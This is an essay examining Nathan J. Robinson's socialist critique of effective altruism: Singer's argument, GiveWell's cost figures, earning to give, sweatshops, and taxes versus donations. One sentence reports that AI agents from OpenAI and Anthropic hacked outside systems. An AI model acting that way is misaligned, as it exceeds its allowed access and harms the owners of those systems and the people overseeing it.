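# Nathan J. Robinson's socialist critique of effective altruism

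## Robinson, effective altruism and the 2022 essay

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good for others with a given amount of money or time. It grew out of a group of Oxford students and philosophers around 2010, influenced by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. It now includes charity evaluators, a careers service, large grant-making foundations and tens of thousands of people who give away a share of their income or choose their jobs with its aims in mind. Nathan J. Robinson, a socialist writer, thinks the movement rests on a bad moral theory and looks for social progress in the wrong place. His main statement of that view is *Defective Altruism*, an essay he published in September 2022 in *Current Affairs*, the magazine he edits.

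Robinson was born in England in 1989 and grew up in Florida. He has a law degree from Yale and a doctorate in sociology and social policy from Harvard. He founded *Current Affairs* in 2015 and set out his politics in *Why You Should Be a Socialist* (2019).

### What effective altruists argue

The movement's founding argument is much older than the movement. Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" while millions of refugees from East Bengal were going hungry, and published it in 1972. The argument has four steps:

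1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving to aid organisations, and most of what they would give up (new clothes, say) is not of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give. Giving is a duty, and someone who keeps the money does wrong.

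The argument depends mainly on step 2, which Singer supports with a story. Singer (2026) retold it briefly in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, a reply to a hostile post from the US Department of War. You walk past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. You would surely jump in, even if it ruined your shoes. Singer then asks what changes when the child is in another country and you could save them by donating. Distance doesn't make the death any less bad. Other people could also help, but you wouldn't leave the child in the pond just because other bystanders were doing nothing.

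How much Singer's principle requires you to give depends on the meaning of "comparable". On a strict reading, you must keep giving until another dollar would hurt you as much as it would help the recipient. Singer also offered a milder version, which lets you stop once giving more would mean sacrificing anything morally significant.

Singer is a utilitarian, meaning he believes the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. His pond argument doesn't depend on this view. Someone who believes in rights, or in special duties to family, can accept all four steps, because they describe one duty and leave room for others. Robinson attacks the movement largely by attacking its utilitarianism, so it matters how much of the movement's case depends on that view.

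The 1972 argument is that people should give, but it includes little guidance on where. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the careers service 80,000 Hours, addressed this in *Doing Good Better* (2015). He opens with the PlayPump, a children's roundabout meant to pump water for villages as children played on it. Donors loved it, but in many villages women ended up pushing it by hand, and it worked less well than the hand pumps it had replaced. MacAskill proposes asking five questions about any attempt to help: How many people benefit, and by how much? Is this the most effective thing you can do? Is the area neglected? What would have happened otherwise? What are the chances of success, and how good would success be?

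Neglectedness means how few resources a problem already receives. Effective altruists usually expect an added dollar to do more good where neglectedness is high, since the easiest work has not yet been done. The question about what would have happened otherwise leads, in the case of careers, to replaceability, the claim that your effect in a job is only the difference between what you do and what the person who would otherwise hold it would do. On this view, a doctor in a well-staffed hospital can't claim credit for every patient she treats, because another doctor would have treated most of them. This reasoning leads easily to earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income.

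### GiveWell's method and figures

Comparing charities is worth the trouble only if they differ a great deal in how much good they do per dollar. GiveWell's *How we work 1 cost effectiveness* (2023) gives the example of one programme that saves a life for $50,000 and another that does so for $5,000, so the same donation does ten times as much good in the second. The $5,000 is roughly GiveWell's estimate for the charities it recommends most highly, while the $50,000 is an illustration.

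GiveWell is an American nonprofit that two people from the finance industry started in 2007, after they and their friends could not find out what their donations achieved. Its researchers assess "funding opportunities", usually one programme in one country or region, because the same charity can do far more good in one place than in another. They estimate the cost of delivering a net or a course of medicine, then the cost of preventing a death, and try to allow for the chance that a government or another donor would have paid anyway. They compare programmes that save lives with ones that raise incomes by using moral weights (numbers for how much each kind of benefit is worth) to put them on a single scale. Opportunities above a set bar are candidates for funding. GiveWell (2017) also gives significant weight to a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence, because the estimates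 have many limitations.

GiveWell (2021) explains the results in a guide that it last revised in November 2025. These are its averages for grants to its four "Top Charities" from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Charity | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child treated | $4,000 |
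| Incentives for immunisation | New Incentives | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child | $3,500 |

The last two columns differ so much because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without one. A net costs $6, while saving a life costs $5,500, or some 900 nets. The cost per life also varies considerably around these averages. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants for the same malaria medicine programme, at about $3,500 per life in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

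Averages can also mislead a donor about the effect of the next gift. Marginal impact is the extra good done by one more person, hour or dollar, given what everyone else is doing. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a charity can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It can spend another $2 million where there is less malaria and save 250 more, at $8,000 each. The average cost over the $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but if the first million has already come in, a new donation saves lives at $8,000 each.

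Singer's October 2026 post credits effective altruists with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. Both totals match GiveWell's *About GiveWell* page. The more detailed guide lists the same number of lives but over $1.45 billion, or about $4,300 a life. Either cost is consistent with the table, so the claim accurately reports what GiveWell believes.

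The figure is still a model's forecast, not a count of survivors. It covers only money that went to the four current Top Charities between 2009 and 2024. GiveWell has not worked out the effect of individual grants from before 2020, so it assumes that each earlier dollar did as much good as the average dollar to the same programme in 2021. It considers this cautious because it thinks lives have become more expensive to save. It makes a similar assumption about donations that it can't trace to a particular project. Singer is also a little generous in crediting the money to effective altruists. GiveWell has had more than 150,000 donors, who may not all think of themselves as effective altruists, and the largest over the years has been a foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

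The totals have since grown. GiveWell (2019), in a tally updated in October 2026, reports directing more than $3.5 billion and expects its funding from 2009 through 2025 to avert over 430,000 deaths. Dividing the first figure by the second would not give an accurate cost per life saved, because the money total runs into 2026 and includes many grants whose main purpose is not to prevent deaths.

According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the organisation raised $616 million in the year to January 2026 and directed $427 million. For the first time, most of the money directed (71%) went to programmes outside the Top Charities, including water treatment, malnutrition, research and some work on government policy. Across all grants, $53 million went to urgent needs caused by cuts in foreign aid. GiveWell expects the year's grants that aimed mainly at reducing deaths to save about 86,000 lives.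 More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries.

### The argument of "Defective Altruism"

Robinson first criticizes the name. He complains that calling yourself an effective altruist implies that everyone else is either ineffective or doesn't care, and he notes with delight that the founders' working title was "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders".

Robinson concedes that when he first heard of the idea, around 2013, he found it "rather compelling". He agrees that people have a duty to relieve suffering, and that it is easy to believe you are doing good while achieving very little. He was told that many charities could say how much they had spent but did not carefully measure the results, and GiveWell's attempt to find out which ones saved lives "made plenty of sense" to him. He accepts checking whether a charity works, but he was put off by the next step,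 from doing good to doing the most good, and by the effort to settle moral choices by arithmetic.

Robinson's example is a conversation he overheard. A graduate student sympathetic to effective altruism was telling a law student not to become a public defender, a lawyer whom the state pays to represent people too poor to hire one. He said she should instead join a big corporate firm and give most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity. He argued that someone else would fill the defender's post if she turned it down, but whoever took the corporate job in her place would probably keep the money. In Robinson's telling, the graduate student concluded that by choosing the defender's office she would in effect be murdering the people her donations could have saved. She became angry, and the graduate student took her anger as a sign that she couldn't face the logic.

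GiveWell's cost estimates show why someone might find this persuasive. At about $4,300 a life, a lawyer who gave away $43,000 a year could expect to save ten people annually, and it is hard to imagine a public defender doing that much more good than a replacement would. But the argument assumes that the replacement would defend poor clients about as well, and that whoever would otherwise take the corporate job would give little or nothing. As Robinson describes the scene, the graduate student offered no evidence for either assumption.

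*Defective Altruism* goes on to show that he was not unusual. Singer defends earning to give in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), and an early talk by MacAskill was titled "Want an ethical career? Become a banker." 80,000 Hours had published an admiring profile of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency exchange founder whose fortune Robinson put at $22.5 billion. The exchange collapsed two months after the essay came out, and the text now includes an update reporting that Bankman-Fried lost 94% of his net worth in a day.

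Robinson blames the career advice on utilitarianism, which he thinks leads to horrifying conclusions unless other moral principles restrain it. He also complains that Singer and MacAskill write at length about donations and careers but say almost nothing about mass movements or taxing the rich. This is his version of the systemic-change objection, also called the institutional critique, which is the charge that effective altruism neglects changes to laws, institutions or the economic order, as opposed to aid delivered within them. Robinson knows the standard reply, which he takes from the philosopher Brian Berkey. If political action does more good than charity, effective altruists should favour it by their own principles, and the objection becomes a dispute among effective altruists. Robinson accepts this logic and even grants that a socialist could technically be an effective altruist,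 but he says his target is the movement as it exists, with its particular leaders, organisations and books.

The second half of the essay attacks longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and the argument that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, which Robinson called "unpersuasive and stupid". He wrote that in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and it has aged badly. Singer's 2026 post cites AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside systems. Robinson's own view has also shifted. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, Robinson said he now understood better why Lovely paid so much attention to the dangers, and saw "few downsides to taking safety seriously". He retracted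 none of his criticism of effective altruism there, and he proposed state control of corporate behaviour as the remedy.

At the end of the essay, Robinson writes that doing good takes dedication and a willingness to do tedious work alongside other people, but very little philosophy. "There's already a form of effective altruism, and it's called socialism," he writes. He urges readers who want to be effective and altruistic to leave the effective altruism movement and help build the global left, where he thinks their efforts would achieve more. He offers no estimate to support this comparison of results, which is the kind GiveWell tries to make between charities.

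## Robinson's objection to utilitarian calculation in Singer and MacAskill

Robinson was attacking utilitarianism well before he wrote *Defective Altruism*. In April 2017 he published a column in *Current Affairs* about Singer and disability, and most of his later writing on the philosophy of effective altruism follows the same reasoning.

Singer's textbook *Practical Ethics* argues that killing a newborn baby is less wrong than killing an adult because a newborn isn't yet a person, in the sense of a being aware of itself as existing over time. Singer discusses a baby with haemophilia whose parents would have another, probably happier, child if this one died. On the "total view", which also counts the happiness of people who will exist only if we choose to create them, it would be right to kill the baby, provided nobody else suffered. Singer presents this as an implication of the total view,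 and also describes a version of utilitarianism that doesn't have this implication. He has said that he doesn't think disabled infants ought to be killed, only that parents should have the option.

The column responded to a *New York Times* piece in which Singer and Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher, defended Anna Stubblefield. A court had sentenced Stubblefield, a Rutgers professor, to 12 years in prison for sexually assaulting D.J., a 30-year-old man with cerebral palsy who had never spoken. She believed he had told her his wishes through a communication technique that researchers have discredited. Singer and McMahan argued that the judge had wrongly excluded evidence of what D.J. could understand. They added that if he really was profoundly impaired, he could neither give nor withhold consent. In that case, they wrote, Stubblefield might still have wronged him, but it was "less clear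 what the nature of the wrong might be". They thought it reasonable to assume he had enjoyed the experience, since he could have struggled.

Robinson calls the point about evidence perfectly reasonable. (An appeals court overturned the conviction two months later, and Stubblefield then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.) He reads the rest of the argument as a defence of rape and headlines his article *Now Peter Singer Argues That It Might Be Okay To Rape Disabled People*. Further down, he says more accurately that Singer and McMahan find it unclear what the harm is. His best point is that their reasoning would also cover infants, who can't understand consent either.

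Robinson then argues more generally that utilitarians reason validly from their premises to conclusions that conflict with people's most basic moral values. Since valid reasoning can reach a false conclusion only from a false premise, he thinks people should give up utilitarianism. He borrows another example from the writer Freddie deBoer, in which a utilitarian in the segregated American South might have to frame an innocent black man, knowing that a mob would lynch him, if this would prevent a wave of worse violence.

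The Stubblefield case is a poor example for this argument. McMahan isn't a utilitarian, and a utilitarian has an obvious reason to disagree with him here, because carers would do terrible harm if they were allowed to treat a lack of resistance as enjoyment. The haemophilia passage supports Robinson's argument much better, because the total view does have the implication described there, and few people can accept it.

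A utilitarian can still ask why shared moral values should settle the matter, when most people once thought slavery was acceptable. Robinson can't treat shared values as decisive either, because later in 2017 he co-wrote an essay that answers "No" when asking whether anything justifies the existence of borders, an answer most people would find absurd. He could reply that he is far more certain that killing babies is wrong than most people are that borders are justified. That seems right, but then his argument depends on weighing convictions against each other, which Singer also does.

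### The trolley problem

Robinson wrote the essay *The Trolley Problem Will Tell You Nothing Useful About Morality* with Brianna Rennix. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can pull a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one. Teachers use it to contrast counting lives with refusing to kill.

Robinson and Rennix complain that the trolley problem removes everything that matters in a real decision. You know exactly what will happen, you can't shout to the workers, and every option is horrible. Above all, nobody asks who set up the choice. After a real accident, Robinson and Rennix would want to know whether the trolley company had cut back on brake inspections to save money. They also describe a law school exercise in which students had to choose three of ten fictional patients to receive a vaccine. The students were soon ranking the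 patients' social worth, and only one group thought of drawing lots. Robinson and Rennix conclude that no individual or small elite should have that kind of power.

This is a good reason to investigate the company, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the switch. Charities with limited budgets constantly face such choices. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) discusses the Oxfam GB head's claim that it would be wrong to work only where schooling is cheap, because that would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell points out that if the same money could educate 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan would abandon 900 more children. A better-organised world might not force this choice on Oxfam, but Oxfam still has to set this year's budget.

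Robinson and Rennix suggest a more realistic trolley problem that is surprisingly close to Singer's drowning child. Five people are in danger, someone offers to save them if you hand over your money, and you make excuses because you wanted to buy something. Robinson and Rennix also say that deciding which of the world's injustices to work on is one of the hardest moral problems, and effective altruists would agree.

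Robinson still used strange hypotheticals himself. In 2022 he illustrated the horrors of utilitarianism by asking whether you should feed a baby to sharks to reduce the risk that a hundred other people will die. If we can't learn anything useful about morality from such cases, this one can't count against utilitarianism.

### Hoel's dilemma

The sharks come from Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who published *Why I am not an effective altruist* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, in 2022. Hoel compares utilitarianism to a poison that effective altruists must either swallow or dilute. Many people would divert the trolley to save five, but hardly anyone approves of a surgeon who murders a stranger and uses the organs to save five patients, although the arithmetic is the same. Effective altruists who swallow the poison have to approve of the surgeon. Those who dilute it add rules about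 rights or harm until they are left with something like "help people", which nobody disputes. Robinson adopts the whole dilemma, arguing that effective altruism is banal without maximisation and leads to repugnant conclusions with it.

Hoel also explains why utilitarianism keeps leading to repugnant conclusions. Suppose every harm could be measured on a single numerical scale, with a hiccup counting as *h* and a shark attack on a girl as *S*. However small *h* is, some number of hiccups *n* will make *n* × *h* greater than *S*, and a utilitarian must then allow the attack if that would prevent the hiccups. Hoel denies that such a scale exists and says we can rank only some goods and evils against each other, an arrangement mathematicians call a partial order.

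That view is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to much of effective altruism. When GiveWell compares what two programmes spend to save a life, both provide the same kind of benefit, so a partial order can rank them. Hoel's objection does apply to the moral weights GiveWell uses to compare preventing deaths with raising incomes. But a donor who refuses to make that comparison still has to decide where to send the money.

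Chappell replies to the dilemma by denying that effective altruists need to start from utilitarianism. He describes their underlying philosophy as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". On this view, promoting people's welfare should be one of your central projects in life, and you can combine it with a belief in rights and with other projects of your own. Hoel would call the rights a patch on a broken theory. This is a fair complaint against some utilitarians, who must either add a rule against killing or derive it from the consequences, but it doesn't apply to people who believed in rights all along.

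What remains may be banal, but Chappell says he would call it a truism only if people didn't neglect it so widely. Robinson and Rennix should sympathise, since they write that the hard part of morality is usually finding the courage and selflessness to do what is obviously right. Hoel thinks effective altruists "add a lot of good to the world" and advises them to keep diluting their utilitarianism. Robinson accepts Hoel's philosophy but dislikes most of what the movement does, so he needs other arguments against its practices.

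### Special obligations

In a note to the 2022 essay, Robinson questions whether people owe equal concern to everyone. He thinks relationships create particular duties. As an American citizen, he has a duty to try to stop his country from committing atrocities, and he may also owe something to his neighbours.

Chappell suggests that people could meet their special obligations first and pursue effective altruism with what is left, much as parents look after their own children and still give to charity. He assumes that those obligations are limited. Duties to neighbours probably are, but it is hard to say when an American has done enough to restrain the US government. The civic duty Robinson describes rests on responsibility for what your own government does. Singer's pond example involves no such responsibility, because the passer-by didn't push the child in. The duty also differs from the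 usual preference for helping people close to home, because many victims of American wars are foreigners.

### The law student and her replacement

Robinson gives no salaries in his story about the law student who was told to skip public defence, join a corporate firm and donate. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who can work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away $100,000.

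Suppose the law student faces the same two salaries, ignoring tax as MacAskill does. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life saved by malaria nets, her $100,000 donation would save about 18 lives a year. Someone else in the corporate job might give 2% of the salary, or $3,000, to the same charity, which would save about half a life. Her taking the job would therefore save between 17 and 18 more lives a year.

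How much her clients lose depends on who would replace her as a defender. In MacAskill's illustration, Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor and her replacement would save nine, so Sophie's contribution is one life a week. If the next applicant would likewise do nine-tenths as much good as the law student, her clients lose a tenth of the value of her work. A year of that work would then have to be worth about 176 lives for the defender's job to do more good. If the office couldn't fill the post, the threshold would fall to under 18 lives.

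Even this is a simplification. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) points out that replacements come in chains, because the person who becomes a defender in her place gives up some other job, which somebody else then takes. For some work, there is also nobody waiting to fill a vacancy. In *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, the socialist argues that when a committed activist is lured away, the movement has one fewer activist.

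Replaceability matters less to MacAskill's case than Robinson's story suggests. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. He reaches that figure by assuming that her donations could pay for two charity workers, that she could give to a charity ten times as cost-effective, and that half the good she would have done in the charity job would happen anyway. The last assumption, replaceability, only doubles the figure. Without it, she would still do 20 times as much good by donating, mostly because she can choose a better charity.

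MacAskill says he is discussing only which career is best from an altruistic point of view, not what anyone is obliged to do. But he ends by describing thousands of brilliant young people who enter "ethical" careers as "each allowing thousands to die". A graduate student who had read that might well have made the accusation of murder that Robinson reports. Robinson comments that the argument is really an indictment of the Wall Street lawyers who keep their money, and that the law student somehow had to make up for their stinginess. This is a good complaint about fairness, but it doesn't change how many people her donations would save.

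### Petrochemicals and camp guards

MacAskill then argues that it is often better to donate from a "morally controversial" career than from a harmless one that pays less. Sophie is now considering a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she refuses, someone else will take it, and the company will emit as much carbon dioxide as before, or perhaps slightly more, since she would at least care about emissions. So taking the job makes nobody worse off, and her donations help other people. MacAskill thinks the possible victims of climate change would themselves ask her to take the job.

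Robinson sees here the outlines of an argument for becoming a concentration camp guard, if the job paid well and someone else would otherwise do it. MacAskill had anticipated this objection, and he classes camp guards with hit men, drug dealers and child traffickers as "reprehensible" careers, which he doesn't defend. He says a morally sensitive person could hardly bear such a job, and taking one would discredit the whole idea of earning to give. He adds that the moral reasons against these careers that don't depend on consequences are much stronger.

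But the petrochemical argument doesn't supply those reasons. Under that argument, harm is no objection to a job if you leave none of the victims worse off than your replacement would. A guard who was no crueller than his replacement would meet that condition. MacAskill also has a separate defence for people who cause harm only as a side effect. A guard couldn't use it, because confining prisoners is the job, but MacAskill treats either defence as enough. He even cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. So Robinson is right that the argument has no limit of its own, and MacAskill has to add one from outside it.

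*If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 post about Wall Street careers on the Uehiro Centre's Oxford ethics blog, had already made the same objection. It found both of MacAskill's practical reasons weak, because people who do dreadful things often think of themselves as good, and bankers had little reputation left to protect after 2008. Chappell answered in the comments that reprehensible jobs involve gross violations of rights, while a banker does harm only indirectly, if at all. The blogger replied with the example of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill. Together the doses kill him, and each hit man still seems guilty, which looks similar to the case of carbon emissions.

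In his 2023 paper, Chappell limits earning to give to permissible careers, and he thinks most careers are permissible. This rules out working as a camp guard but doesn't specify exactly which careers are permissible. MacAskill's list of harmless, well-paid jobs includes engineering, private medicine and flying planes, so much of his advice would still hold even if he were wrong about petrochemicals.

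Robinson also accepts some harm for a greater benefit, so he too has to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable harm. Printing and posting his magazine, *Current Affairs*, uses resources and adds a little to climate change, and he presumably thinks that informing his readers is worth it. He can still object to the petrochemical job because it does far more harm, but not merely because it contributes to harm.

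MacAskill's other historical example, Friedrich Engels, should give a socialist pause. Engels was earning to give when he worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing costs.

### Bankman-Fried and the retreat from earning to give

Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous example of earning to give. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) recounts that MacAskill met him in 2012, when he was a student at MIT, and advised him to earn to give. The charitable Future Fund of his exchange, FTX, later committed $14 million to MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. According to Mounk's *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, Bankman-Fried had misappropriated much of his customers' cash and spent enormous sums on himself by the time FTX collapsed.

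Replaceability can't excuse any of this, since there is no reason to think another founder would have stolen the same money. The case exposes a gap in MacAskill's paper, though it doesn't prove that utilitarianism turns people into thieves. MacAskill considers the danger that rich colleagues will corrupt a donor, but imagines only that the donor will stop giving. He suggests that donors announce their intentions publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing. Bankman-Fried had done so, and his reputation for generosity may have made people trust him more.

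By then 80,000 Hours had long stopped presenting earning to give as the standard route. In July 2015 the organisation stated in the title of a post that few people should make it their long-term plan. According to the Uehiro Centre post, MacAskill admitted that pushing the idea so hard had been partly a marketing strategy, and explained that effective altruist organisations were now shorter of talent than of money. He didn't mention the harm that bankers might do. Robinson suspects that left-wing populism had made it embarrassing to recommend banking to idealistic students. He has some grounds for this, since MacAskill worried openly about the movement's brand, but the shortage of talent is also a good reason for the change.

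That came two years later, in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote. By default, it advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even if you expect to do more good overall, because you might be violating someone's rights, have probably overestimated the benefits, and can usually find a harmless job that is nearly as good. It makes an exception when the benefits are vastly greater than the harm, and gives 100 times as a rough guide.

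The article tests this on a financier who earns $200,000 and gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to save about seven lives by its estimate. It values the donations at over 50 times the harm done by an average job in finance. Since this is below 100, the next test is whether the work deceives or exploits anyone, which rules out selling misleading mortgages but not trading against other investors. The article also rules out weapons development and fraud, citing Bankman-Fried on the latter. It adds that oil and gas "might also qualify", a much more cautious position than telling Sophie to take the petrochemical job. Robinson's 2022 essay quotes the 2013 paper at length but doesn't mention this article.

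### Sweatshops

Robinson's other main example of a horrible conclusion is MacAskill's claim, in *Doing Good Better*, that sweatshops are good for poor countries. Passing Time's *Sweatshop Labor and the Exploitation Problem* quotes MacAskill calling sweatshops "absolutely horrific places to work" but saying that the alternatives, such as scavenging from dumps or back-breaking farm labour, are worse. A boycott would therefore push workers into something worse. *In Defense of Sweatshops*, by the economist Benjamin Powell, gives the example of a factory in Bangladesh that laid off 50,000 children after a US senator proposed banning imports from countries that used child labour in sweatshops.

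Robinson answers that a choice made under desperate poverty tells you very little about what people want. In a passage on child labour quoted in Econlib's *Good Bad and Terrible Options* (2024), he writes that he would send his child down a mine if the alternative were starvation, but he still wouldn't want to. Econlib replies that free-market economists understand this, and that banning the bad option without changing anything else leaves the family with the catastrophic one.

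His magazine, Current Affairs, has since argued in *There Is No Defense For Sweatshops* that brands could afford to pay much more, because some advocates put labour at only 1 to 3% of the cost of clothing. The article also notes that many garment workers haven't chosen their conditions at all, because employers have taken their passports. Before the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 people, managers had ordered workers back into the visibly failing building and threatened them with the loss of a month's wages if they refused.

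These arguments partly address different questions. MacAskill is advising shoppers, while Robinson and his magazine are judging employers and the system that gives workers such poor options. You can consistently hold that a factory exploits its workers and that a boycott would hurt them, and *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Dangers of Theoretical Oversimplification* describes such a position. Shoppers would prefer to buy from factories in poor countries that treat people decently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that MacAskill considers this option only briefly, through the example of Fairtrade coffee.

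MacAskill's argument also depends on the factual claim that factory jobs are better than the alternatives. The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon tested this claim in Ethiopia in a study published in 2018. Five firms had more applicants than jobs, so the researchers randomly assigned applicants to a job offer, a grant of about $300 with business training, or a control group. After a year, the job offers had done little to raise incomes. The factories provided more hours than informal work but paid less per hour. Most people who took the jobs soon quit, and factory work increased serious health problems. The grant and training raised earnings by a third.

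This is awkward for MacAskill, because the alternatives paid no less and were rather safer. It also doesn't fit well with the picture of trapped workers, since most of them left. A follow-up after five years found that the differences between the groups had almost entirely disappeared, including the gains from the grant. The experiment also couldn't measure whether factories make a whole country richer over decades, which is the main reason many economists favour them.

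## Robinson's case for collective political action over individual giving

Robinson wants an economy in which no one has to make choices like the one between a sweatshop and a rubbish dump, and he calls it socialism. He argues for it in *Why You Should Be a Socialist* (2019) and in interviews and talks about the book.

### What Robinson means by socialism

Robinson starts from a moral reaction and comes to economics later. In a 2020 talk at Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, he said that socialists identify with the people at the bottom and are outraged that some have so much while others have so little. He calls this the socialist ethic. In a socialist economy, which would put this ethic into practice, workers or the public would own the major industries and wealth would be far more equal.

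Robinson doesn't think government ownership alone makes an institution socialist. Answering questions from a libertarian student, Robinson (2019) counted public libraries as socialist because society as a whole owns them, but said they would no longer be socialist if a small elite controlled them. He leans towards worker co-operatives over nationalised industries, and says nobody yet knows the best design.

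His immediate demands are more modest and include national health insurance, free public colleges and a $15 minimum wage. He expects each success to win recruits. He thinks that once people find that public health insurance makes their lives easier, they will support bigger changes such as worker control of industry.

This plan needs a lot of people. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Robinson borrowed the labour organiser Jane McAlevey's distinction between mobilising, which means getting people who already agree with you to turn out, and organising, which means winning over people who don't. Robinson thinks a minority can't achieve much without organising. He had also seen how slow the alternatives can be. In The Nation's *Nathan J. Robinson Wants You to Be a Socialist*, he recalls working as a law student on a prison-conditions lawsuit that had already lasted 25 years.

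Robinson considers generosity part of the socialist ethic, but he objects that charity doesn't change who holds power and depends on the goodwill of the rich. He told the student that if people were angels, private charity might pay for everyone's health care.

Micah Uetricht, an editor at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, raised two doubts about Robinson's book in Bookforum's *Socialism Butterfly*. He argued that most people's indignation burns out, so a mass movement must also offer its members a better life. He also objected that Robinson sides with libertarian socialists, who Robinson says hate government, while supporting programmes that need a bigger state. Robinson's argument about taxes also requires a bigger state.

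### The advice in Singer's and MacAskill's books

Robinson's best evidence that effective altruists neglect movements is the advice in their books. *Doing Good Better* ends by suggesting that readers give regularly, write a plan for living as an effective altruist (by giving, buying different things or changing career), join the movement's mailing list, and tell other people about effective altruism.

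Singer's *The Life You Can Save* (2009) ends with seven steps, the last of which is only a statement that the reader has now made a difference. In the other six, readers pledge part of their income on the book's website, choose some charities, decide how much to give and donate it, and tell others. They also ask their employer to deduct 1% of everyone's pay for charity unless they opt out, and ask their political representatives to direct foreign aid only to the world's poorest people.

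In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson says the likelihood that Singer's plan will end poverty is "approximately nil". Singer promised only to make the reader part of the solution, but Robinson is right about the plan's emphasis, since only one of its eleven items concerns government. Robinson also notes that neither *Doing Good Better* nor *The Most Good You Can Do* mentions Fight for $15 or Justice for Janitors, two campaigns to organise low-paid American workers.

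MacAskill does address politics in *Doing Good Better*, where he estimates the value of a vote. He puts the chance that one American's vote decides a presidential election at 1 in 60 million, and supposes that the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 314 million Americans. Multiplying these gives about $5,200, so voting is like making a large donation. But this estimate helps an individual decide whether to vote, while Robinson wants to know how to build a majority.

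### The tax and the banker

Robinson writes that if Wall Street bankers should give some of their money away, taxing them would work better than waiting for them to donate it. A tax applies to every banker, and it doesn't rely on anyone keeping a promise to give through a 30-year career.

This compares a whole tax with a single donor. No individual can enact a tax, so the fair comparison is between what one person could donate by working at a bank and what that person could add to the campaign for the tax.

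Suppose a banker gives $100,000 a year for 30 years, or $3 million in all. An organiser spends the same 30 years campaigning for a tax that would transfer $1 billion once. If her work raises the chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, it adds $3 million to the expected transfer, the same amount the banker gives. If the tax would transfer $1 billion a year for ten years, an increase of 0.03 points would be enough to match him.

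That is harder than it sounds, because she won't be campaigning alone. If 10,000 organisers together raise the chance of the one-off transfer by 30 percentage points, each adds an average of 0.003 points, worth $30,000. To match 10,000 bankers, they would need a tax that transfers $100 billion. National taxes can raise that much, so the argument holds, but only for large reforms.

The real probability is very hard to know. MacAskill could draw on statistical work on elections, which are frequent and fairly similar, but campaigns to tax the rich are rarer and vary widely. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, a 2023 interview with the historian Émile Torres, Robinson says you can't measure your individual impact in a political movement. He told The Nation that he had "absolutely no idea" whether the left would succeed, and that he preferred determination to hope.

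That is honest, but it leaves him without support for his essay's claim that taxing the rich is "far more effective" than earning to give. It also doesn't show that the banker does more good than the organiser. If you can't tell whether the organiser adds 0.03 points or 3, her work could be worth anything from $300,000 to $30 million.

The comparison also depends on who gets the money. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it is worth 20 times as much to someone with a twentieth of the income. An American working full time at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000 a year, and someone living on $2 a day has about a twentieth of that. If the tax helps the American and the banker gives cash to the person on $2 a day, the organiser must add 6 percentage points instead of 0.3.

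Robinson writes that the state could move the money to "where it can do more good", but somebody would have to work out where that is. He faced a version of this problem when the student asked him about rare diseases. Britain's National Health Service might refuse one patient a treatment costing 400,000 because the same money could save ten others. Robinson conceded that a fair way of choosing might look partly utilitarian, but said the real solution was to fund the service properly. More funding would mean fewer such choices, but a government trying to help everyone in the world would still face many of them.

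Earning to give is also compatible with political organising, since the banker's $100,000 a year would pay for an organiser or two. Robinson, "only partly" joking, invites effective altruists to send large cheques to his magazine.

### Neglectedness and rising returns

Robinson thinks effective altruists undervalue movements because they keep asking what difference one person makes. He quotes 80,000 Hours advising readers that they probably can't do the most good by working on popular causes, such as health and education in Britain or America. The organisation also ranked climate change below its top priorities, partly because the world was already spending over $640 billion a year on it. Robinson replies that the climate movement desperately needs to be larger, and that this way of thinking steers people away from "projects where together we can collectively make a huge difference".

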